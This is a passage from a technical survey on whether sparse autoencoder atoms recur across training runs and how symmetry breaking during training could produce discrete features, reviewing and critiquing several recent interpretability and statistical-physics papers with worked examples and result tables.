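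The best evidence for a common core of atoms comes from comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders on two models that turn texts into vectors. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 atoms, about 70% of the atoms had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 atoms. This counts against the common view that general atoms simply split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. But these recurring atoms make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so we can learn little about the rest from this result.

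### Atoms that do not recur

Gerasimov and colleagues compared individual atoms across 96 TopK autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. About 52% of atoms had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, 10% had one in at most 5%, and relatively few fell in between. The unstable atoms tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable atoms, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their rarity. Longer training reduced the share of unstable atoms only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

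Although the unstable atoms differed between runs, they occupied similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds a different basis for the same region, so some rotational freedom remains. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, eight of them active at a time, and placed 20 of the atoms in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a learned atom from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. We would expect this from the spark condition, because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent.

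The evidence from GPT-2 itself is weaker. The unstable atoms effectively spanned 59–65% of its 768 dimensions, or more than 450, which constrains them much less than a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their mechanism may not explain every unstable atom.

### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Two autoencoders with identical dictionaries can still describe the same input differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this with a dictionary that includes four atoms in one plane. For example, if the four atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the point (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, and also the sum of the other two. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, but they have no atom in common. Someone who had labelled the four atoms would therefore find different concepts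 in the same input depending on the encoder.

Nelson and colleagues identify three obstacles to stable codes and propose a remedy for each.

- Most autoencoders allow only positive coefficients, so the dictionary often contains both an atom and its near-opposite. The remedy, which they take from earlier work, is to keep the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.
- Nothing in ordinary training keeps atoms that are active together distinct. Checking the restricted isometry property for every combination of atoms is infeasible, so they check it only for combinations that the data produce. They add a penalty equal to the average of (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of D_SᵀD_S, where D_S contains the atoms in a combination. For two atoms with cosine c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, and the penalty is c².
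- A linear map followed by a cutoff may be too simple to find the best code. They replace it with an encoder that revises its code over five steps, using a learned matrix through which the atoms already active can raise or lower the scores of the others.

They prove that two autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if co-occurring atoms are distinct enough, the combinations are varied enough and reconstruction errors are small enough. After the paper was accepted, they used AI to help formalise the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. They found that their original assumption about variety was too weak and corrected it.

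The theorem requires far better reconstruction than autoencoders achieve. With 40 active atoms, its condition limits the error to roughly 1% of a representation's length, even if the atoms are perpendicular. In experiments on Pythia-160M, the typical error was about 40%.

The table shows the overlap between the codes of retrained autoencoders, measured as the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either. Each column adds one remedy to those before it. All the dictionaries had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time in the two real models.

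| Data | TopK | Signed coefficients | Penalty | Five-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, atoms in random directions | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Synthetic, atoms in clusters | 0.149 | 0.393 | 0.497 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M (text) | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.356 |

On synthetic data, the three remedies together almost solve the problem. On Pythia, signed coefficients alone work best, raising the number of active atoms that agree from about 23 to 31 out of 40, while all three remedies together do slightly worse than plain TopK. Between runs, the TopK dictionaries for Pythia had an average cosine of 0.81, similar to the figure from Song and colleagues, but a code overlap of only 0.398. Atoms can therefore score well on consistency even when runs differ considerably in which atoms an input activates.

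The five-step encoder reconstructed Pythia's representations best but gave the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that real representations, unlike the synthetic ones, have no exact sparse code.

### Putting the atoms in order

Sparsity can determine the atoms but not their order. To determine the order as well, Wang and colleagues use a loss that averages the reconstruction errors from using only the first atom, only the first two, and so on. Swapping two atoms usually changes this loss, which favors putting the most useful atoms first.

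They state that under the spark condition and with positive coefficients, minimizing the loss recovers the true atoms in order of frequency. This cannot be right in general, because the order depends on how much error each atom removes, not just how often it is active. Suppose one atom is active in ten inputs with a coefficient of 1, and a perpendicular atom is active in five inputs with a coefficient of 3. Keeping only the frequent atom leaves a squared error of 45, while keeping only the rare one leaves 10, so the rare atom is recovered first.

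The method still worked well on synthetic data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, where the average cosine between learned and true atoms was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, the order of the atoms was more consistent between runs than in Matryoshka autoencoders, an earlier design that orders atoms only in a few nested groups. But the atoms agreed less between runs on average. Only the leading atoms agreed better, up to a cutoff somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048. Fixing the order evidently does little to determine the less important atoms.

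### Reproducible patches

Even a perfectly stable dictionary could divide something continuous into arbitrary pieces. Suppose representations are spread evenly around a circle of radius one, and a dictionary has eight atoms, of which only one can be active at a time. The best arrangement spaces the atoms 45 degrees apart and assigns each point to the nearest one, with an error of at most 0.38. Rotating all eight atoms by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so separate runs could disagree.

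If the data are slightly denser in some parts of the circle, one position of the atoms may fit better than any other, and every run could find the same eight atoms. A researcher might then name eight concepts, although the circle has no gaps and nothing in the data marks the boundaries between those concepts.

Nelson and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders similarly. Each combination of k atoms spans a flat patch, and together the patches approximate a curved surface. Their theorem gives conditions under which separate runs find the same patches, but it does not require the surface to have natural divisions, and it assumes that the coefficients within a patch vary continuously. Some researchers think language models contain such curved features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an argument that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of atoms.

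Conversely, a dictionary can contain the true atoms even if it varies between training runs. When Song and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 160 atoms on data built from 80, the true atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with their learned counterparts, but two runs agreed with each other only at 0.77. The spare atoms allowed several good matches for the same true atom, and the matches learned differed between runs.

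Stability is still a useful check on interpretations that sound convincing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few atoms recurred between runs, yet automatically written explanations of the atoms could still score well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) likewise concludes that high explanation scores do not show that an autoencoder has recovered anything the network learned. Neither check would reveal the problem with the eight atoms on the uneven circle, which would require examining the representations between neighbouring atoms.

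## What symmetry breaking is and how it happens in training

A dictionary of eight atoms spread around an even circle can be rotated without loss, yet each training run ends with eight particular atoms. This is an example of symmetry breaking, a term physicists use in two senses. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, follow the usual definitions. Symmetry breaking is *explicit* if the objective loses the symmetry. It is *spontaneous* if the objective keeps the symmetry but the system settles into a less symmetric state.

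### A circle of minima, or only four

Let x be a point in the plane, and suppose that a system moves downhill on

V(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)².

V equals 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere on the circle of radius one. Rotating the plane doesn't change V but moves every point on the circle, so a system that settles at one of these points has broken the rotation symmetry spontaneously. The gradient, 4(‖x‖² − 1)x, always points along the line through x and the origin, so the direction of a tiny initial displacement determines where the system settles. With small steps, a system that starts at (0.006, 0.008) ends at (0.6, 0.8). A system that starts exactly at the origin never moves, because the gradient there is zero.

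Subtracting a small term from this function, such as 0.1(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴), turns the circle of minima into four separate minima on the axes. At distance r from the origin in the direction at angle t, x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ equals cr⁴, where c = cos⁴t + sin⁴t. The lowest value of the new function in that direction is −0.1c/(1 − 0.1c), which is about −0.111 on the axes, where c = 1, and −0.053 on the diagonals, where c = ½. The extra term breaks the rotation symmetry explicitly and leaves only the eight signed permutations. The system then breaks part of this remaining symmetry spontaneously when it settles at one of the four minima.

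| Function | Its symmetries | Its minima |
|---|---|---|
| (‖x‖² − 1)² | all orthogonal maps | every point at distance 1 |
| the same, minus 0.1(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) | eight signed permutations | four points on the axes, at distance 1.05 |
| the same, plus 0.1(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴) | eight signed permutations | four points on the diagonals, at distance 0.98 |

The last two functions have the same symmetries but different minima. So knowing that a network's activation function or optimiser respects only signed permutations is not enough to predict whether representations will gather on the axes or between them.

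The number of outcomes depends on how many symmetries leave the final state unchanged. Applying a symmetry to a minimum always gives a minimum, but it may be the same one. Two of the eight signed permutations leave the point (1.05, 0) unchanged, the identity and the one that flips the sign of the second coordinate, so there are 8/2 = 4 outcomes. Among the rotations of the plane, only the rotation by zero degrees leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so there is one outcome for each angle.

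When a continuous symmetry breaks spontaneously, each run therefore picks one direction from a continuum of equally good ones. The set of possible directions is discrete only if the symmetry is discrete from the start or something reduces it explicitly. Interactions between several units can produce separate points within one run, as they do for the eight atoms, but the whole arrangement can still be rotated, so a single network is poor evidence for preferred directions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) points out that one trained network can look as if its symmetry were broken while the distribution over trained networks stays symmetric.

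### Goldstone modes

Moving around the circle of minima doesn't change the energy. In physical systems that extend through space, slow variations along such a direction travel a long way, and physicists call them Goldstone modes. Sound and the waves in magnets are examples.

*Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (Iqbal, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents networks with an analogous free direction. In the simplest design, each activation is a complex number z, which has a length and an angle. The activation function replaces the length |z| with tanh(|z|) and keeps the angle, so rotating all of a layer's inputs by some angle rotates all its outputs by the same angle. The input layer, the output layer and the tasks don't have this symmetry.

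The behavior of a deep network of this kind depends on the size σ of its random initial weights. If σ is below 1, each layer multiplies the average squared length of the activations by at most σ². For σ = 0.9, a hundred layers shrink it more than a billionfold, so the activations for every input end up near zero, the only point that rotation leaves unchanged. If σ is above 1, the lengths settle at a positive value and the overall angle still depends on the input. Iqbal and colleagues call this the broken phase. The correlation between the activations for two different inputs slowly decays in size from layer to layer, but its angle stays exactly constant.

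They tested this by training 100-layer networks without residual connections or normalisation on small pictures of clothing for five passes through the data. The equivariant networks began to learn at about σ = 1, as predicted. Networks with the same activation function but unrestricted weights learned poorly. Iqbal and colleagues caution that the analogy with physics is loose, since nothing makes neighbouring neurons in such a network align as neighbouring atoms in a magnet do. For the origin of concepts, it matters that the broken symmetry preserves an angle, which varies continuously. It therefore helps information survive but doesn't divide it into categories.

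### Choosing a description and changing a function

Each minimum in the plane is a different state of the system, but different weights in a network may compute the same function. It therefore matters which kind of symmetry breaks, and Ersoy and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

| Symmetry | What it preserves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | the network's function | swapping two neurons along with their weights |
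| Data or task | what the task requires | mirroring a photograph of a cat, which is still a cat |
| Contingent | the features required so far | changing the response to an input that the task does not yet involve |

Architectural symmetries are the redundancies described earlier. They connect parameter settings that compute the same function, so which one training settles on affects only the function's description, such as the order of the neurons. Breaking a symmetry of the data or task can change the function itself, for example if a network responds differently to a photograph and its mirror image. Such a symmetry carries over to the loss only if the transformation also preserves the distribution of the data.

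Contingent symmetry is easiest to see in the paper's smallest model, which has four weights and computes f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂. Suppose the loss is at first ½(a₁b₁ − 1.2)². Changing a₂b₂ then changes the function but not the loss. Adding ½(a₂b₂ − 0.8)² removes this symmetry, because the loss now depends on a₂b₂ too. The group of weight rescalings that leave the loss unchanged has four dimensions with neither term, three with one and two with both. The remaining two dimensions are architectural, since multiplying aᵢ by a nonzero number and dividing bᵢ by it never changes the function. Ersoy and colleagues count removing a contingent symmetry as explicit breaking, because the objective has changed.

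They also consider what happens if the task stays fixed and a penalty on the squared weights, (γ/2)(a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂²), becomes weaker. The penalty explicitly breaks the rescaling symmetry of each pair, leaving only the freedom to reverse both signs. When γ is above 1.2, the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. Below 1.2, the first pair has two minima, a₁ = b₁ = √(1.2 − γ) and a₁ = b₁ = −√(1.2 − γ). At γ = 0.3, these are 0.95 and −0.95, and both give the product 0.9. The second pair's minima become nonzero once γ falls below 0.8.

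Leaving zero changes what the network computes, because the network starts to use x₁, but the choice between the equivalent values 0.95 and −0.95 has no effect. More generally, a symmetric state is often a poorer network, and leaving it can change the function. In this model, however, the two features are separate because the target has two separate terms, not because symmetry breaking created them.

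Researchers also apply the term to deliberate changes in architecture that explicitly break a redundancy. Bürgin and colleagues, for instance, use it for any modification that leaves fewer weight settings that represent the same function, such as fixing some weights at random values.

The training algorithm can break symmetries explicitly too. The gradient penalty described earlier, which approximates the effect of finite steps, differs between rescaled versions of the same network, so rescaling is no longer a symmetry. Rotations and reflections remain symmetries because they preserve the length of the gradient. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer from this that discrete symmetries such as permutations can still break spontaneously. They suggest that this may be related to sudden learning but don't test the idea.

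### How identical neurons come to differ

The gradient for a neuron's weights depends on those weights, the layer's input and the error passed back from the output, so two neurons in a layer with identical input and output weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. Ziyin and colleagues state this as a theorem for any group of orthogonal maps g that leave the loss unchanged. Differentiating L(gθ) = L(θ) gives ∇L(gθ) = g∇L(θ). At a symmetric state gθ = θ, so the gradient is also symmetric. Each step of gradient descent from there leads to another symmetric state, in which the layer behaves like a smaller one.

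For example, suppose a network must output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1, and it computes ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x).

| Starting weights | Final weights | Final outputs for 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

In the first row, both neurons are off when x = −1, so neither receives a gradient from that input, which the network gets wrong. In the other rows, the starting values separate the neurons, and each learns to handle one input. Those rows end with the same function and differ only in which neuron handles which input.

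A tiny difference is not always enough. Starting weights of 0.50 and 0.51 would also leave the network stuck, because both neurons would still respond only to x = 1. Small differences grow only if the symmetric state is unstable, and then they grow exponentially at first. If every step multiplies a difference by 1.1, a difference of 0.001 reaches 1 in 73 steps, and one of 0.0001 needs only 24 more.

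Physicists have studied symmetry breaking since the 1990s in "committee machines", networks with one hidden layer, by training one (the student) to imitate a fixed network (the teacher). *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) describes Saad and Solla's finding that the error stays on a long plateau while each student neuron resembles all the teacher's neurons equally. The error falls again once small initial differences between the student's neurons have grown and each has specialised.

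*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) finds a similar plateau when the student's filter is wider than the teacher's, so that the student can learn the teacher's filter at several positions. A random start is asymmetric by about 1/√D, where D is the number of input dimensions, and the student leaves the plateau after a time proportional to log D. It would never leave if it started exactly symmetric. If the filters have the same width, the only solution is symmetric, and the student reaches it without breaking symmetry. Some wider filters also allow a symmetric solution, with the teacher's filter in the middle, but the student never ended there in simulations with large D.

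Specialisation can be gradual or sudden, even for the same activation function. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) calculates that ReLU neurons begin to specialise smoothly as the amount of training data passes a critical value. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) finds a sudden jump in specialisation for ReLU networks when training is nearly free of noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* treats sharp transitions as a property of particular models.

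Symmetry breaking may also be only the first step in learning. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), neurons that happen to align with the target then receive much larger updates, which strengthens their alignment. A theory that included symmetry breaking but not this feedback predicted the onset of learning, but its predicted error then fell much more slowly than a real network's.

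In all these teacher-student models, the student must break its symmetry to learn the teacher's neurons one by one, but the researchers built those neurons into the task. The results explain how a network can come to represent separate things that already exist in its task. They don't show whether it would form separate units if the task had no such things.

In *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*, Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026) looked for specialisation among the attention heads of a trained version of BERT with six transformer blocks and twelve heads per block. They trained a classifier to predict hidden words from the last block's attention outputs, then silenced all the outputs except those of one head. On average, a single head correctly predicted 3,507 different tokens at least once, compared with 23,188 for all twelve heads together. Nothing in the training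 procedure assigns particular tokens to particular heads, so the researchers attribute the specialisation to spontaneous symmetry breaking from random initial weights.

The paper extends the claim to single neurons, where the evidence is weaker. With only one of the 768 outputs active, the classifier correctly predicted about 3.7 tokens at least once, with an average accuracy of 0.405 on those tokens. Guessing among 3.7 tokens would give about 0.27. But the classifier predicted those few tokens for nearly every input, and only about 3% of these predictions were right. A classifier that receives a single number can also choose only a limited set of answers. In a related task with 64 possible labels, the number of labels recognised from one neuron was close to the maximum the classifier's weights allowed. Whether a group of neurons came from one head or several also made little difference.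 A useful control would be to rotate the 768 outputs randomly before training the classifier. If single coordinates then did equally well, the result would be little evidence about neurons in particular.

### Does learning speed up when symmetry breaks?

In a 2025 position paper, Ziyin and colleagues propose that the breaking and restoration of symmetries in the weights largely determine how networks learn, how complex they become and what representations they form. To measure the breaking, they define the *symmetry-breaking distance*

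Δ = ‖θ − Pθ‖²,

where θ is the vector of weights and Pθ is the average of gθ over all the members g of the group. The distance is zero exactly when every member leaves θ unchanged. For example, let one neuron have input weight 2 and output weight 3, and let another have 4 and 1. Averaging over the original and swapped orders gives both neurons the weights 3 and 2, so Δ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

They measured this distance while a student network learned from a teacher network. Both had five layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer and tanh activations, and the training set had 300 examples. The student started with weights near zero, so all its neurons were nearly identical. The researchers sorted the first layer's neurons by the size of their weights, measured the distance between each neuron and the next, and recorded when each of the 63 distances passed a threshold. Over 50,000 steps of gradient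 descent, the loss alternated between plateaus and rapid drops, and the distances tended to pass the threshold during the drops. Networks with quadratic and sine activations gave similar results.

The coincidence fits the theory but does not establish causation. A network that starts near zero has to enlarge its weights to learn anything, and larger weights also tend to lie further apart. The distances might therefore cross the threshold because the network is learning quickly. The comparison is also visual, and it depends on a chosen threshold, which is between 0.05 and 0.2 in the paper's experiments. The theorem about symmetric states more firmly supports a narrower claim, that a network has to leave an exactly symmetric state before it can use its full capacity.

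Training can also restore symmetry. A student network trained with weight decay ended with more nearly identical neurons when its labels were noisier, its inputs were weaker or its teacher network had fewer neurons. Ziyin and colleagues explain this as a competition between the data, which push neurons apart, and regularisation, which pulls them together. They acknowledge that symmetry alone may therefore be insufficient, and that some of the same phenomena may occur without it. For example, they attribute neural collapse, in which a classifier maps all the inputs of a class to nearly the same representation, to symmetry and regularisation together.

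### When prototypes split

A clustering model shows more directly how a symmetric state could turn into separate categories. Suppose we try to describe a cloud of representations z using K prototypes μ₁, …, μ_K. Each point belongs partly to every prototype, with a share proportional to exp(−(β/2)‖z − μₖ‖²). The *precision* β controls how sharply the shares favour the nearest prototype. We place the prototypes to minimise

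−E log Σₖ exp(−(β/2)‖z − μₖ‖²),

where E is the average over the data. This loss doesn't change if the prototypes swap places. At low precision, all of them do best at the mean of the data, which is the symmetric state.

With two prototypes, a short calculation shows when that state becomes unstable.

1. Let y be a point's position relative to the mean, and move the prototypes to εu and −εu, where u is a direction of length one.
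2. The two exponentials add up to 2 exp(−(β/2)(‖y‖² + ε²)) cosh(βε u·y), so the loss is a constant plus (β/2)ε² − E log cosh(βε u·y).
3. For small t, log cosh t is about t²/2 − t⁴/12. If σ² is the variance of the data along u, the loss is therefore approximately

constant + (β/2)(1 − βσ²)ε² + (β⁴/12)E(u·y)⁴ ε⁴.

4. The coefficient of ε² becomes negative when β exceeds 1/σ². The direction with the largest variance, λmax, is the first for which this happens, at β = 1/λmax.

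Beyond this threshold the prototypes move apart along the direction of greatest variance, and the ε⁴ term stops them at a finite distance. The starting positions determine which prototype goes which way, so the swap symmetry breaks spontaneously.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives the threshold for any number of prototypes and credits Rose, Gurewitz and Fox with finding it in 1990 for a fixed dataset. For K prototypes at precision β, the curvature of the loss for moving them apart along an axis is (β/K)(1 − βσ²), where σ² is the variance of the data along that axis. If the data have variances 4 and 1 along two axes, the threshold is β = 1/4. At β = 0.5, two prototypes have a curvature of 0.25 × (1 − 2) = −0.25 along the first axis and 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 along the second, so they separate only along the first.

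The threshold and direction of the split depend only on the covariance of the data, so a split is no evidence that the data contain clusters. For example, an elongated Gaussian cloud with variances 4 and 1 has the same covariance as two separate clusters whose first coordinates are 2 and −2 and whose second coordinates have variance 1. In both cases, the prototypes separate when the precision passes 0.25. At a precision of 0.3, they settle 0.81 from the mean in the Gaussian cloud and 1.32 from it in the clustered data, so the size of the split does give some information about clusters.

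If the variances are equal, every direction becomes unstable at the same time. The prototypes then move along a random direction, just as the system in the plane moved to a random point on the circle.

### Can the threshold detect new concepts?

Yang attaches a set of prototypes to a network during training as a probe that learns from the network's representations without influencing them. Both the probe's precision β and the network's covariance change over time. Yang tracks the ratio of β to the critical value 1/λmax and defines a concept as emerging when this ratio passes 1. This definition is appealing because it requires no labels.

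Yang trained TopK sparse autoencoders with 2,048 atoms on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, whose weights stayed fixed. An atom's *purity* is the share of its 100 most strongly activating tokens that belong to the most common part of speech among them. Across atoms, the rank correlation between purity at a given step and purity after 20,000 steps was 0.03 at step 46, 0.16 at step 261 and 0.41 at step 1,000.

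| Atoms, ranked by purity at step 1,000 | Average purity at step 20,000 |
|---|---|
| Top tenth | 0.82 |
| All active atoms (one run) | 0.58 |
| Bottom tenth | 0.47 |
| Chance level | 0.22 |

Early purity therefore predicts final purity. Yang calls this a "feature lottery", because random differences early in training seem to determine which atoms become interpretable. The fairest measure of the prediction's value is how far 0.82 exceeds 0.58, the result of picking atoms at random. The result also held in autoencoders of a different design and in dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 atoms, where the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.41. When atoms were split into five groups by token frequency, the correlation within each group was between 0.37 and 0.51, so common words don't explain the result.

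These results show that atoms keep some of their early character, but they don't firmly link this to the threshold. Atoms that change less and less during training would show rising correlations whether or not they passed through an instability. Yang dates the onset to step 261 because a measure of how much representations vary within a class peaks there, not because the threshold was directly seen to be crossed then. Just past the threshold, all the prototypes separate along a single line, the direction of greatest variance, so that instability alone cannot give 2,048 atoms their different directions. Later splits within each group might do so, but Yang leaves testing for them in autoencoders to future work.

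Yang also proves that atoms keep their directions after the split, assuming each atom's initial displacement is large compared with the noise. In a simulation, the correlation between early and late directions was 0.95. In d dimensions, the approximation in the appendix requires the displacement to be more than √((d − 1)/2) times the noise scale. This threshold is about 2 in the ten-dimensional simulation, where the displacement was about 5 times the noise scale. It would be about 20 in Pythia's 768 dimensions, and Yang doesn't report whether real autoencoders meet it.

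The other main experiment concerns *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and much later starts to generalise quite suddenly. Yang trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 97, with three runs for each strength of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Threshold crossed at step | Generalised at step | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37 | 8,900 | 3 of 3 |
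| 0.3 | 36 | 38,150 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 36–37 | 147,167 | 3 of 3 |
| 0 | 36 | not within 50,000 steps | 0 of 3 |

Every run crossed the threshold at almost the same time, long before the network memorised its training data at around step 250. The runs without weight decay also ended with the highest ratio. Yang concludes that crossing the threshold makes a network eligible to generalise, and that weight decay then determines how long it stays on an unstable plateau. Weight decay clearly has a strong effect, but Yang stopped the runs without it after 50,000 steps, and runs with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 took longer than that to generalise. The experiment therefore can't show that networks without weight decay never generalise.

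It is also unclear whether the network itself is on the unstable plateau, because the state that loses stability at the threshold belongs to the probe, whose prototypes can separate without changing the network. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) instead studies instability in the network's own loss. It analyses two-layer networks in which the amount of data and the number of input dimensions grow together. Above a critical ratio of data to dimensions, the loss surface has informative downward-curving directions after a first phase of training, and following them lets the network learn the relevant features. The paper offers this as an explanation of grokking. Unlike instability in a passive probe, this kind of instability could in principle change what the network represents.

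The way the probe learns may explain why every run crosses the threshold. While the prototypes are all at the mean, the best-fitting precision is 1 divided by the average variance. The threshold is 1 divided by the largest variance, so it is lower than the best-fitting precision unless all the variances are equal. With variances of 4 and 1, for example, the precision moves towards 1/2.5 = 0.4 and passes the threshold of 1/4 = 0.25 on the way. A probe that starts below the threshold, as Yang's does by design, should therefore cross it on almost any data, including the representations of an untrained network, if the prototypes stay together long enough.

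Some networks begin beyond the threshold. Yang found this for an image classifier with random weights and for a small, untrained language model. The trained Pythia model's representations were also past it from the start, because their largest variance was about 380 times the average. Yang's probe therefore showed no moment of emergence in these cases.

Yang ran a control with a single, perfectly round cluster. The prototypes separated only about 1/27 as far as they did with two clusters, and in a random direction. This shows that the probe needs a direction of high variance to find a consistent split. The missing control is a single elongated cluster, which by the calculation above has the same threshold and direction as two clusters with the same covariance.

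Crossing the threshold therefore shows that the probe's precision has become high enough for its prototypes to separate along the direction in which the representations vary most, not that a concept has emerged. Yang partly accepts this and calls the split necessary but not sufficient for meaningful structure. In one of Yang's tests on handwritten digits, the prototypes split but matched the ten digits with only about 26% accuracy, and two prototypes captured 80% of the images.

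The ratio may still be useful for monitoring. When Yang changed the settings of a self-supervised image model, the ratio differed from a normal run's at epoch 2, but cluster accuracy did not differ until epoch 10. However, a difference in the ratio did not indicate whether the change was harmful. By epoch 50, accuracy had fallen to 25% in one altered run and risen to 70% in another, compared with 55% in the normal run. Yang trained only one network per setting and chose the cutoffs afterwards.

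## Experiments that remove a symmetry and look for discrete structure

Yang's probe doesn't affect the network, so it can't show whether a symmetry shapes the network's representations. A more direct test is to train two sets of networks that differ in one symmetry and compare what they learn.

### Moving the special directions

Bird's proposal that activation functions draw representations towards certain directions is hard to test in an ordinary network, because those directions are also the neurons' axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), Bird separated the activation function from the neurons by applying tanh along other directions. If b₁, …, bₙ are perpendicular directions of length one, the activation function becomes

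σ(h) = tanh(h·b₁)b₁ + … + tanh(h·bₙ)bₙ.

This is ordinary tanh if the directions are the neurons' axes, and otherwise it is tanh in rotated coordinates.

Bird trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs. To see where the compressed representations lay, Bird rotated a "spotlight" through the plane of two special directions and measured the share of representations within a cone around it (26 degrees to each side in the main example). After training, but not before, this share rose and fell as the spotlight passed the special directions. In a network with ten neurons, rotating the spotlight between the neurons' own axes or between random directions gave almost no signal.

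The clusters therefore follow the activation function rather than the neurons. But they did not always form on the special directions. When Bird used n + 1 evenly spaced directions in n dimensions, representations in small autoencoders gathered as far from those directions as possible, while representations in larger autoencoders gathered around them. Every network in the study had special directions, so the results don't show what happens without them.

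### Removing them

Bird's later experiment supplied the missing comparison, using two versions of tanh:

f(h) = (tanh h₁, …, tanh hₙ) and g(h) = tanh(‖h‖) h/‖h‖.

The elementwise version, f, is equivariant under signed permutations. The other, g, changes a vector's length but not its direction, so it is equivariant under all orthogonal maps. The two functions agree on vectors that lie along a coordinate axis but differ on vectors between the axes.

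| Representation | Elementwise tanh | Rotation-equivariant tanh |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (1.00, 0) | (1.00, 0) |
| (3, 4) | (1.00, 1.00) | (0.60, 0.80) |

The 53-degree rotation used earlier takes (5, 0) to (3, 4). It also takes (1.00, 0) to (0.60, 0.80), as equivariance requires, but not to (1.00, 1.00).

In the simplest autoencoders, one layer compressed the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR photograph to 18 numbers. The network then applied the activation function, and a final layer reconstructed the photograph. Bird examined the 18 numbers as they were before the activation function. To keep other parts of training from favouring the axes, Bird used Gaussian initial weights, gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam, and no normalisation layers. Bird chose reconstruction over classification because classifiers usually give each class its own output axis. Bird trained five networks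 with each activation function for up to 125 passes through the data.

With this design, the rotation-equivariant networks cannot favour the neurons' axes on average, because a rotated set of starting weights is as likely as the original and leads to a rotated result. The experiment could still show whether the elementwise networks favour those axes, and whether the equivariant networks form clusters in any direction at all.

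To visualize the 18-dimensional space, Bird projected the representations onto the plane through each of the 153 pairs of axes. Each plane included only representations whose projections kept at least 75% of their length, meaning those within about 41 degrees of the plane. Bird then overlaid all 153 planes in one density plot.

With elementwise tanh, the plots showed narrow beams on the axes or halfway between them, and occasionally at other angles. The beams sharpened during training. With the rotation-equivariant version, the distributions were mostly smooth. Late in training, about 200,000 points passed the threshold in a typical elementwise network, compared with about 2,000 in an equivariant one. The beams point in discrete directions, but representations lie at many distances along them.

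Here the architecture breaks the symmetry explicitly, because elementwise tanh is not symmetric under rotation. Spontaneous breaking has a smaller role. Signed permutations still connect many equivalent directions, and each network settled on some of them early in training.

### How a later function affects an earlier layer

The beams appeared in a layer that comes before any activation function, so they are not just a result of tanh squashing its inputs into a cube. The influence comes through the gradient. Let h = Wx + b be the representation of an input x, let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation function's output, and let J be the matrix of that function's derivatives at h. If we update W and b with learning rate η, the representation of the same input changes by

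−η(‖x‖² + 1) Jᵀu.

The activation function therefore affects training updates to h in the same way as it affects any other small change in h. Suppose h has length 2 and the gradient pushes it at right angles to its current direction. In two dimensions, elementwise tanh multiplies this push by 1 if h lies on an axis and by 0.21 if h lies halfway between two axes. The equivariant version multiplies it by 0.48 whatever direction h points in.

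Over many steps, such differences could make representations accumulate in some places and leave others empty. Bird derives the formula for one layer and one step, and it does not predict whether the beams form on the axes or between them.

### Other functions and deeper networks

Tanh flattens out for large inputs, which could itself produce clusters, so Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU. Leaky-ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, so it is equivariant under permutations but not sign flips. Bird also built two variants that are equivariant under both, and a third that is equivariant under rotations.

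| Activation function | Equivariant under | Typical result in the first compressed layer |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise tanh | signed permutations | beams on the axes or between them |
| Leaky-ReLU | permutations | one pair of opposite beams between the axes |
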